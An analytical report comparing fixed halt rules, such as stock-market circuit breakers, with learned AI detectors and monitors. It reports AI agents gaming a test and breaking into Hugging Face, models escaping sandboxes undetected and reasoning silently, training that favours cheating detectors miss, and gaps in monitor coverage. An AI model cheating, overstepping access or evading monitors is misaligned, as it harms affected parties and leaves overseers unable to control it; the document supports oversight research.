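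The agents kept gaming the test in this case, but secrecy led them to try to get past a stricter rule that didn't exist, and they did more damage that way than the cheat itself had required. In the earlier example of a bank with a secret cut-off, an applicant who overestimated the cut-off gave up because each extra point would have cost her money. The agents had no such expense, and OpenAI found that they rarely gave up even when a task appeared impossible. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Hiding a rule may discourage someone who has to pay for each attempt, but it is less likely to discourage an AI agent with a large budget and no accepted way to stop.

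The comparison with a halt trigger is imperfect. The agents aimed to satisfy the grader, whereas a model that aimed to avoid a halt would try not to set off the trigger. The agents also had a detailed description of the wrong rule, which probably misled them more than no description would have. Telling them the real rule would not have made the test valid. Agents told that a flag was sufficient might have left Hugging Face alone, but OpenAI could then have recorded their cheating as success.

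OpenAI's proposed remedy changes the model's incentives rather than the secrecy of the rule. OpenAI is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. A model has less reason to guess at the rule when these responses are rewarded.

### Training a model against a detector

A model can game a learned detector too, even if it doesn't know the detector exists. If an alarm reduces the model's reward during reinforcement learning, training favours any behaviour that produces fewer alarms. The model may stop misbehaving, or it may misbehave in ways the detector doesn't recognise.

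Suppose a model gains 10 points for cheating on a task it can't otherwise solve, gets nothing for failing honestly, and loses 20 points if the detector raises an alarm. The detector catches one kind of cheating 90% of the time and another kind 20% of the time.

- The kind it usually catches earns 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −8 points on average, so training discourages it.
- The kind it usually misses earns 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6 points on average, so training reinforces it.

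The detector raises fewer alarms as the model moves from the first kind of cheating to the second, and the developer could easily mistake this for an improvement. With a penalty above 50 points, neither kind would raise the model's average score. But a form of cheating that the detector catches only 5% of the time would need a penalty above 200. If the detector also raised a false alarm in 1% of honest attempts, that penalty would lower the average score for honest work by two points, and the model would learn to avoid harmless actions that look suspicious.

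A fixed rule has the same problem when a developer uses it in training, because the penalty never applies to anything the rule doesn't measure. But people can read a fixed rule and look for the gap in advance, while the gaps in a learned detector are usually found by trial and error. Training provides an enormous number of trials.

OpenAI's investigation found that training can strengthen cheating even when no detector is involved. In one training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected network settings and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. A developer therefore can't avoid the dilemma by leaving its detectors off.

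Developers can use some graders to shape the reward and a separate monitor to decide when to halt. Anthropic changed its training classifier for the same reason, to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Separation only works to the extent that the tools make different mistakes. If a company builds its graders and its monitor from the same model, or trains them on the same examples, a system that learns to satisfy the graders may also learn to get past the monitor. A more independent monitor is safer in this respect, but the company then has to resist using the monitor's alarms to train away the behavior that triggers them.

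## What fixed thresholds miss, and when they halt needlessly

A fixed rule can fail even when nobody tries to get around it. It measures a proxy for the danger, such as a price, which can stay low while the danger grows or rise when there is little danger. Its threshold can become outdated as markets or technology change. It also covers only the cases that the people who wrote it foresaw. Any of these faults can cause a miss or a false alarm, and the US stock market's circuit breaker has had both.

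### October 1997: a limit that went stale

The first US circuit breaker, adopted in 1988, set its limits in points on the Dow instead of percentages. As share prices rose over the following years, the same drop in points amounted to a much smaller percentage fall.

| Date | First limit | As a share of the Dow | Second limit | As a share of the Dow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 points | 12% | 400 points | 19% |
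| July 1996 | 250 points | 4.5% | 400 points | 7% |
| October 27, 1997 | 350 points | 4.5% | 550 points | 7.1% |

In 1988 the regulators who recommended the breaker foresaw this problem and expected quarterly reviews to keep the limits near 12% and 20%, but the limits didn't change for eight years. In 1996 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, urged the exchanges to raise them. The exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points early in 1997, which the SEC approved but still thought too low. On October 27 the Dow fell 554 points and set off both halts. A 12% limit would have been about 926 points that day, so trading would have continued.

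Critics of the first halt included the regulators' own staff, who called it unnecessary in a 1998 report for the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a committee of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. The staff found no dramatic loss of liquidity (the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much), no backlog in the computer systems and no widespread panic selling. Most traders waited. When trading resumed, half of the S&P 500 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange opened within two minutes, compared with six minutes on an ordinary morning. The Dow had fallen by as much on 11 earlier days since 1945, so this was not the kind of historic crash for which regulators had designed the breaker.

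The second halt may have done more harm. The staff saw no clear magnet effect before the first one, because the Dow came within seven points of the limit at 1:59 p.m. and then recovered about 70 points. But after trading resumed, S&P 500 stocks fell by 0.10% a minute, more than three times as fast as before the first halt. The staff thought fear of an early close might have sped up the selling, but they couldn't prove it from a single event.

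Another New York rule had become outdated in the same way and fired much more often. When S&P 500 futures fell by 12 points, the "sidecar" held automated orders for baskets of stocks in a separate file for five minutes so that the exchange could look for a serious imbalance between buyers and sellers. The exchange had chosen 12 points in 1988 to match a limit at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The Chicago exchange later widened its limit to 15 points and then 25, but the New York exchange kept 12. The sidecar fired 37 times in 1997 alone. No pause since its introduction had revealed an imbalance large enough to justify halting a stock.

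In April 1998 the exchanges changed the breaker's limits to 10%, 20% and 30% of the Dow and agreed to recalculate them every quarter. Regulators also wanted the market to close normally whenever possible, so the new rule did not halt trading for a 10% fall at or after 2:30 p.m.

### The Flash Crash

That exception mattered on May 6, 2010. Share prices had been falling moderately all day, partly because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:42 p.m. the Dow was 3.9% below its previous close. Five minutes later it was down 9.16%, according to *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* by Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC. The Dow regained most of that five-minute drop in about a minute and a half.

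The market-wide breaker did not trip. The Dow fell by slightly less than 10%, and that late in the day even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading. Only a 20% fall would have, and it would have closed the market until the next morning. The 1998 revision had removed one cause of false alarms, but in doing so it left the last hour and a half of the day almost unprotected.

The Dow was also a poor measure of the trouble. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes a brief but serious shortage of liquidity. About 86% of US-listed securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price, but some of the others traded for a penny. Shares in Procter & Gamble, one of the largest US companies, fell by 36%. An index averages over its members, so it can fall too little to trigger a halt even when trading in some of them has broken down. The Dow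 fell far enough to halt trading in 1997, when the market still worked, but not in 2010, when the market stopped working properly for several minutes.

Some of the penny trades came from a second rule, which required certain trading firms to quote both a buying and a selling price at all times but didn't check whether they were willing to trade at a sensible price. Firms that didn't want to trade could comply with a "stub quote", such as an offer to buy at one cent, which they never expected anyone to accept. Once the real buyers had gone, automatic sell orders went through at those prices.

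A different trigger, called Stop Logic, did fire at 2:45:28 p.m., pausing trading in E-mini S&P 500 futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange for five seconds. It detects potential cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down to another trader's level and set off another sale. Suppose the futures stand at 1,060 and the waiting stop orders would together take the price to 1,050. That ten-point fall would exceed the six points, or about 0.6%, that the exchange allowed for the E-mini, so Stop Logic would pause trading before the cascade began. The pause gives other traders time to send in new orders.

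E-mini prices rebounded after the pause. Stop Logic is also a fixed rule, with a written test and a number, so the Flash Crash doesn't show that only a learned detector could have caught the problem. Stop Logic did better than the market-wide breaker because it calculated how waiting orders were about to move prices, while the breaker measured how far prices had already fallen. Its response also suited the event better, since a half-hour halt starting at 2:47 p.m. would have left investors stuck near the lowest prices of the day.

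The rebound doesn't prove that the pause caused it, and the pause did not protect individual stocks. Procter & Gamble reached its lowest price at 2:47:15 p.m., almost two minutes later. Some luck was involved too, because the exchange had originally built Stop Logic for thin overnight trading. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke.

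The SEC approved a new rule the following month. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes it as requiring exchanges to stop trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The rule didn't depend on the Dow, and it would probably have halted trading in many of the stocks that collapsed on May 6.

### Whether the March 2020 halts were needed

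Chen criticizes the four halts in March 2020 for relying on price as the signal, not for where the threshold was set. He points out that a major shock was hitting the real economy, so prices had good reason to fall. In Vereckey's account, he says a breaker based on price alone "is probably not a great idea" and recommends looking for more direct evidence of disorderly trading.

His case is strongest for March 18, when the number of shares available at the best prices was still mostly close to normal just before the halt. That halt looks unnecessary by the standards the regulators' staff applied to October 1997.

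The other three halts are harder to judge because they came so soon after the opening. Markets had traded so little by then that the lack of dysfunction is weak evidence that none was coming. The World Federation of Exchanges found that market conditions generally improved after the halts, but they might have improved without them.

Regulators could act on Chen's advice and still use fixed rules. For instance, they could require both a 7% fall in the index and a halving of the shares available at the best prices before halting trading. That rule would have let trading continue on March 18. But each extra condition is another way for the rule to miss a crisis. Stub quotes, for example, can make a market appear to have buyers when nobody wants to buy.

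### How the Critical threshold stopped work on Astra

AI developers face the same problem of choosing a signal. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is the clearest case so far of a written AI threshold leading to a stop. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High", one level below Critical. On the evening of August 6, 2026, after a few days of test results, it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it announced a partial pause the next day.

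The threshold was only one cause of that summer's slowdown. Earlier the same week, according to Axios, OpenAI staff said at a security conference that the company was slowing its testing while it upgraded its security. In its September account, OpenAI said the two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes this as the company's first pause in development over safety concerns and reports that OpenAI attributed it to both the incident and Astra's rating. The threshold's clearest effect was therefore the narrower stop on August 7, during which Astra work that met the new requirements continued.

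By September 1, OpenAI had stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

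A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could still have argued that Astra didn't meet a strict reading of the threshold, which refers to "many" hardened systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, later reported on attacks against a simulated company network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it without human help in every completed run. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that was 12 runs out of 12, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.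 AISI says the result supports the Critical rating for both Astra models.

AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Switching off the safeguards doesn't affect the rating, which concerns what a model can do. The missing defenders and the extra access matter more, because they made the target easier than a well-run company's network.

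### Whether OpenAI had already passed its own threshold

Before OpenAI said anything about Astra's rating, several AI safety experts argued that the two models that carried out the July break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model OpenAI had not released, had already reached the Critical level. In its framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the models qualified on a plain reading of the framework. They had worked without human direction over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws.

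OpenAI did not say whether it agreed. A spokesperson told Nolan that a review was under way. In September the company called Astra the first model it had designated Critical. This implies that it hadn't designated the earlier two Critical, but it didn't explain why in the announcement.

A model can meet the Critical threshold in two ways, and whether the break-in qualifies may depend on which one applies. The first requires working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems. Johnson conceded that the break-in might not meet this requirement, because the models may not have shown that they could take control of the core of an operating system. The second doesn't specify severity, but requires a model to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The break-in seems closer to this description, although it's debatable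 whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether a request to solve a hacking test counts as a high-level goal.

The wording also refers to what "the model" can do, but the agents in July shared their discoveries on a message board. It doesn't specify whether the model has reached the threshold if a group of agents can do something that none of them could do alone.

AISI's results partly support OpenAI, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the simulated network. But they don't cover the unreleased model, and failing on one artificial network doesn't cancel out a successful attack on a real company. OpenAI may well have been right that neither model met the full definition, but it is much harder to see how it could have ruled out in late July that either one did. In August, "cannot rule out" was enough to stop some of the work on Astra.

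The dispute made less practical difference than it suggests, because OpenAI restricted its frontier models in its research clusters immediately after the break-in. But OpenAI did so by its own decision, not because the rule required it. A threshold is of limited use if nobody can tell whether it applies to an event it seems to describe.

A similar dispute arose in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. Critics said the company had not put in place the protections against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI replied that those protections were necessary only when a model could also work on its own for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. Johnson pointed out to Nolan that the models behind the July break-in clearly had it.

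### Ability is not inclination

Even a clear capability threshold would measure only part of the danger, because it leaves out what a model tends to do with its abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated below the Critical threshold, unlike Astra, yet it took part in the break-in and Astra did not. OpenAI later built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the incident, with tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol was the more dangerous model. It tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the original setting, while Astra never did.

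In September, however, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Both results can be right, because a model may respect limits in one setting and ignore them in another. Neither could have changed Astra's rating, so a developer that wants to stop a model because of its conduct also needs a behavioural trigger.

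### What training compute leaves out

Compute thresholds are even further removed from the danger. For a standard language model, a common estimate of training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. This is just under the EU's figure of 10²⁵, which brings extra legal duties rather than a halt.

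A developer can do this calculation before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. That is an advantage for a rule meant to stop a dangerous model from being built.

But the compute needed for a given ability falls as algorithms improve. Suppose it halves every year. After four years, a developer could match a model that once took 10²⁵ operations with about 6 × 10²³, far below the limit. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would let more developers train ordinary, harmless models above it. The Dow limit of 1988 became more prone only to false alarms, and raising it would have fixed that. A compute limit can become more prone to both misses and false alarms at the same time, so raising or lowering it makes one of them worse.

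Training compute also doesn't account for much of what happens after training. Developers can give a model better tools, let it reason for longer or run many copies together, as in the July break-in. Measuring the compute a model uses while it works would not fully solve this either. For example, on OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text.

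The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey therefore had good reason to reject compute as the sole test of whether a system is too dangerous. Compute works better as an easy way to choose which models to examine closely.

### The defence of fixed rules

People can find many of a fixed rule's misses by reading it. In 1996, more than a year before the first halt, regulators could see by simple division that 250 points had shrunk from 12% of the Dow to 4.5%. Anyone who read the 1998 rule could see that a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. would not stop trading. Within days of the announcement of the July break-in, Johnson could point to the phrase in OpenAI's framework that might decide the dispute, without access to the company's models or data. A learned detector has no such phrase to examine, so critics usually have to find its misses by testing it.

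Fixed rules also don't need training data, which matters when the danger is rare. The US market-wide circuit breaker has halted trading on only five days. Its designers had one recent crash to learn from in 1988, and OpenAI wrote its Critical threshold years before any model reached it. In either situation, a detector trained only on real cases would have had almost no examples.

When a fixed rule fails, people can change it openly and check the new version against the old failure. The 1998 thresholds, set each quarter as percentages of the Dow, would not have triggered either halt in October 1997, because the Dow fell by only 7.2%. The 2010 rule for single stocks came a few weeks after the Flash Crash, and anybody could work out which stocks it would have halted.

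These advantages help only if somebody acts on what they find. The exchanges took months to raise the 1988 limits after regulators complained, and then didn't raise them enough. An amendment can also create a new gap, as the 2:30 p.m. exception did. The risk is greater when a company amends a rule that restricts its own work, as OpenAI is doing now.

People reading a rule are also much more likely to spot flaws in cases they can already imagine. A careful reader of OpenAI's framework in 2025 might have asked how many systems count as "many", but few would have thought to ask how the threshold applies to a crowd of agents exchanging notes on a message board that their developer didn't know about.

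## How learned detectors work and where they err

A learned detector depends less on that kind of foresight because it can respond to new behaviour that resembles the examples or general description its developers supplied. AI companies mostly use classifiers that work on the numbers inside a model and monitors that read what the model writes and does.

### Classifiers that use a model's activations

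A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, known as activations, on the way to choosing the next one. A simple activation classifier takes one of these lists, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A standard formula then turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

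The a's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The classifier raises an alarm if the score is above a chosen cut-off.

Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the weights are 2, 1 and 1.5, the constant is −3 and the cut-off is 0.8. A token with activations of 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2 gives z = 1.6 − 0.5 + 1.8 − 3 = −0.1. The score is about 0.48, which is below the cut-off, so the alarm stays off. A few tokens later the activations are 1.5, −0.2 and 1.6, which gives z = 2.2 and a score of 0.90, so the alarm goes off.

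Developers collect sessions that people or other AI models have labelled harmless or dangerous, and a training program adjusts the detector's weights until the dangerous sessions tend to score higher. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes such detectors for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and their classifiers can detect it while the model is still working.

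OpenAI runs activation classifiers at every token a model produces, so even a low error rate per token can cause enough false alarms to be a nuisance over long sessions. If a classifier wrongly fired on one harmless token in a million, and a typical session had 10,000 tokens, about 1% of harmless sessions would set off an alarm. The true share would probably be lower, because errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together.

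### Monitors that read reasoning and actions

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that overseers can search this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

A chain-of-thought monitor typically works in four steps:

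1. A program collects an agent's written reasoning, its commands and their results.
2. The program sends them to a second AI model, with instructions describing what counts as concerning.
3. The second model returns a score or category, often with a short reason.
4. The program compares the result with a cut-off and raises an alarm if it is high enough.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper variation in use at Anthropic. After each reply, the system prompts the model that wrote it to assess the conversation and report whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it.

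Both kinds of detector end in a fixed rule, because an ordinary program checks the detector's number or category against a criterion that somebody chose. The US stock market's circuit breaker similarly compares the fall in the S&P 500 with a 7% limit. Anyone can calculate that fall, but a detector's output comes from training that nobody can fully inspect.

### Where to put the cut-off

Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions every day, ten of them dangerous, as in the earlier example. If its detector now catches 95% of the dangerous sessions but still wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

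The table shows the effect of moving the cut-off for a hypothetical detector. The detector's scores for harmless and dangerous sessions follow separate bell curves of equal width. Cut-offs are in standard deviations above the average harmless score.

| Cut-off | Dangerous sessions caught | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 99% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
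| 3.1 | 95% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 3.7 | 85% | 100 | 8.5 | 8% |
| 4.3 | 68% | 10 | 6.8 | 40% |

From the top row to the bottom, false alarms fall from 10,000 a day to 10, while misses rise from about one every twelve days to three a day. Training a better detector would improve every row, but with any given detector the company can only choose among the rows.

Adding a second check can work better than moving the cut-off. Suppose the company keeps the 95% detector and passes its alarms to a slower, more careful one, which confirms 90% of the real alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones. About 10 false alarms and 8.6 real ones remain each day, so nearly half are real, and the company still catches 86% of the dangerous sessions. It would catch only 68% of them if it used the first detector alone and set the cut-off to give as few false alarms. OpenAI's monitoring also uses a second check.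 Its activation classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events, using more computing power as a case is escalated.

As with a grader and a separate monitor, this only helps if the two stages make different mistakes.

### When a doubtful alarm justifies a halt

It can make sense to halt on an alarm that is probably false. Let H be the cost of a needless halt, L the cost of letting a dangerous session continue, and p the probability that a session is dangerous once the alarm has gone off. Halting costs (1 − p)H on average, and carrying on costs pL. Halting is therefore cheaper when

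p > H / (H + L)

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a needless halt, the company should halt whenever the probability of danger is above about 0.01%. With the 95% detector on its own, 0.94% of alarms are real, so the company should halt on every alarm. That would be true even if a miss were only 106 times as bad as a needless halt.

The answer changes if each alarm halts many sessions. Stopping one session for a few minutes does little harm. If every alarm stopped all million sessions, a needless halt might do a million times as much harm. A miss would then do only a hundredth as much harm as a needless halt, so the company should wait until it was 99% sure. A detector with many false alarms can therefore be a good trigger for stopping a single agent but a bad one for stopping a whole training programme.

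The rule also depends on how common dangerous sessions are. With the same detector, and a miss still 10,000 times as bad as a small halt, stopping on every alarm is no longer worthwhile if fewer than about one session in 9.5 million is dangerous. No company knows the actual share well, because it can't count the dangerous sessions its detector missed. Halts also don't always prevent the harm. If they typically prevented only a tenth of it, L in the formula would shrink to a tenth of its value and the threshold would rise to 0.1%, which the alarms in the example would still exceed.

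It is harder to decide whose losses the formula should count. A company pays for its needless halts, but other people may suffer most of the damage from a miss. If the company expected to bear only a thousandth of that damage, its threshold would rise from 0.01% to about 9%, and it would see no reason to act on any of the alarms in the example. A fixed cut-off set by the company may reflect this calculation without anyone saying so.

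### How many attacks monitors catch in tests

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 gives some of the most specific public figures for a monitor of a company's own agents. The monitor was an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, instructed to look for signs of sabotage in coding sessions. Anthropic tested it on four sets of attacks. The last column of the table adds a rough calculation of the lowest true catch rate that would still give the monitor a one-in-twenty chance of scoring this well.

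| Attacks | Number | Caught | True rate could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle attacks in simulated sessions | 187 | 91% | 87% |
| Simple attacks supplied by AISI | 37 | 100% | 92% |
| Attacks supplied by researchers linked to Apollo Research | 46 | 98% | 90% |
| Real sessions edited by hand to contain an attack | 5 | 100% | 55% |

The most realistic test has only five attacks, so a monitor that catches barely half of such attacks could still catch all five by luck. The larger sets give tighter estimates, but only for attacks like the ones in them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model, generated the 37 simple attacks, and a newer model may misbehave in less obvious ways.

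Anthropic called this an early pilot and had not tested the whole system. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, filtered out common false positives before anyone read the results, but the tests did not include that filter. If the monitor catches 91% of attacks and the filter wrongly discards a fifth of those, the whole system catches about 73%.

The monitor also ran on only a sample of actions, at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. Each check covered everything the agent had done so far in the session, so a later check could still catch an earlier harmful action. Suppose each action independently has a 10% chance of prompting a check. If an agent does something harmful and then takes five more actions, the chance that at least one of them prompts a check is 41%, and with twenty more actions it is 88%. Sampling therefore works reasonably well when many actions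 follow the harm, but badly when the harm comes at the end of a session.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommended raising coverage from 10% to nearly 100% and having people try to defeat the monitor. METR also criticised the report's separate tests of the model's alignment for relying on artificial scenarios, which a model may recognise as tests. Anthropic's simulated attacks on the monitor are artificial too, so the 91% catch rate may not hold in real work.

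### False alarms and costs in everyday use

Anthropic's monitor produced about 10,000 positives a week. Neither the monitor nor employees found anything in real use that would have contributed significantly to the catastrophes the report considers. Halting automatically on every positive would have stopped something about once a minute without preventing any sabotage of that kind. The filter and an automated summary reduced the material to review, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. By August, about 50 a week were reaching human reviewers, according to rud.is (2026), a blog that examined Anthropic's later risk report.

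Self-assessment has a measured false-positive rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. At this setting, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Zhang and colleagues used that classifier as the reference, so these detection rates leave out harmful conversations that both missed. A 1% false-positive rate may be tolerable for deciding which conversations to examine more closely, but it would be much too high for cutting off users automatically.

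An earlier OpenAI monitor of the company's internal coding agents raised far fewer alarms than self-assessment. According to AINews's summary of OpenAI's results, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions over about five months, and roughly 1,000 produced moderate alerts, or fewer than one in 10,000. Many of those alerts came from deliberate tests, and no session reached the highest level of severity. The lower alarm rate doesn't show that the monitor is more accurate, because the two systems check for different things in different traffic. A low rate could mean either that little went wrong or that the monitor missed a lot.

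Missed cases are harder to count than false positives. When AISI built a monitor to find cheating in its own tests, it revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives. To estimate what share of cheating the monitor missed, AISI ran it on cases that people had found by hand. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, which is sensible because people find the more noticeable cheating first, so the monitor will probably do better on those cases than on the ones nobody has spotted.

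OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that models use while they work, not to the whole cost of developing them, and the figure varies a lot between workloads. The weighted sums account for very little of this. A simple classifier with 10,000 activations needs about 20,000 operations per token, while a model with 100 billion parameters needs around 200 billion to produce the token. Most of the extra computing power probably goes to the investigators, which have to work through long stretches of activity. Self-assessment needs less at this stage because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to read a short instruction and write a few more words.

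### Sessions without a detector

Some of the worst known gaps occurred because detectors were not running, rather than because they were inaccurate. Anthropic's classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on one stream of contractor traffic for eleven months, until April 2026. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, considered this the most serious disclosure in the company's August risk report. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the monitor OpenAI says would have caught the July break-in early was not running at the time.

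Coverage is easier to check than accuracy, since an auditor can list every place where models run and see whether each has a detector. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test claims about monitoring. The evaluators would first check whether monitors cover every internal use, then whether the monitors would detect a rogue agent and whether they are trustworthy. Trustworthiness is a concern because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, which may share the faults of the models they watch.

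A company can later search its records for incidents it missed, but by then it is too late to halt them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes one such search, made after Claude models had reached the open internet during tests. The first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, about 2% of the total, so Anthropic used its own models, along with tools for studying models' internal workings, to determine what had happened. One incident from January came to light only in August.

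### How far monitors can be relied on

In May 2026 AISI judged that existing oversight methods largely worked well. It listed more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and warned that the methods depended on features of current AI systems that might not last, such as reasoning in readable text. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of these features were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

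A monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning has less evidence when the model needs to write less of it. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The hardest problems that any previously tested model could solve this way would take the student about 6 minutes.

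AISI also measured how a monitor performed when it could see a model's actions but not its reasoning. It told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. It was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The results are reason for concern about one kind of monitor under unfavourable conditions, but they aren't a general failure rate.

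UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still describes monitors as a core way to stop an agent before it does harm. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published the same day, acknowledges that many techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

The companies' own researchers have reached similar conclusions. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how stages of development affect two rough indicators: how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models that did better in pretraining, where they learn to predict large amounts of text, also reasoned better without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over written reasoning. OpenAI expects written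 reasoning to become less useful to monitors as models grow more capable.

This makes activation classifiers more important, because they don't depend on what the model writes. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the Anthropic team that studies the inside of models has shifted towards such methods for this reason. Some of Anthropic's monitors are already built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

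The decline of written reasoning may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its final answer. The reward doesn't come from a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. They deliberately made three models' reasoning less useful to monitors, and the added training improved it in all three. In models without this damage, the training helped both monitors and activation classifiers predict unsafe answers. The results are promising, but a large commercial model may lose readable reasoning for reasons other than deliberate damage.

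### Cases unlike the training examples

An activation classifier scores every session, including those unlike its training data. Its weights reflect whatever separated the dangerous examples from the harmless ones, which may not be the danger itself. If all the dangerous examples involved hacking, the classifier might learn to recognise technical talk about security. It would then flag honest security work and give a low score to an agent that falsified a research result.

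Chain-of-thought monitors are better suited to unforeseen situations because they can apply a developer's general description of a concern to cases the developer never listed. This ability is the main argument for using a learned detector, and it has some support from real use. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

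But what a monitor can catch depends on its instructions and the material it receives. A monitor that reviews one session at a time may miss a plan spread across messages on a shared board, because each message can look harmless on its own. Real catastrophes are rare, so developers also rely on simulated ones, which reflect dangers they have already thought of. Learned detectors therefore reduce the need to anticipate dangers but don't eliminate it.

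### Retraining that changes the test

Retraining a detector can change which sessions it stops while every published number stays the same.

The classifier with weights of 2, 1 and 1.5 gave one token a score of 0.90. If the company adds new examples and retrains it, the weights might become 1.4, 1.4 and 1.3, and the constant might change from −3 to −2.6. The same activations would then give a score of 0.79. The company's written policy would be unchanged, with the cut-off still at 0.8, but that token would no longer set off an alarm.

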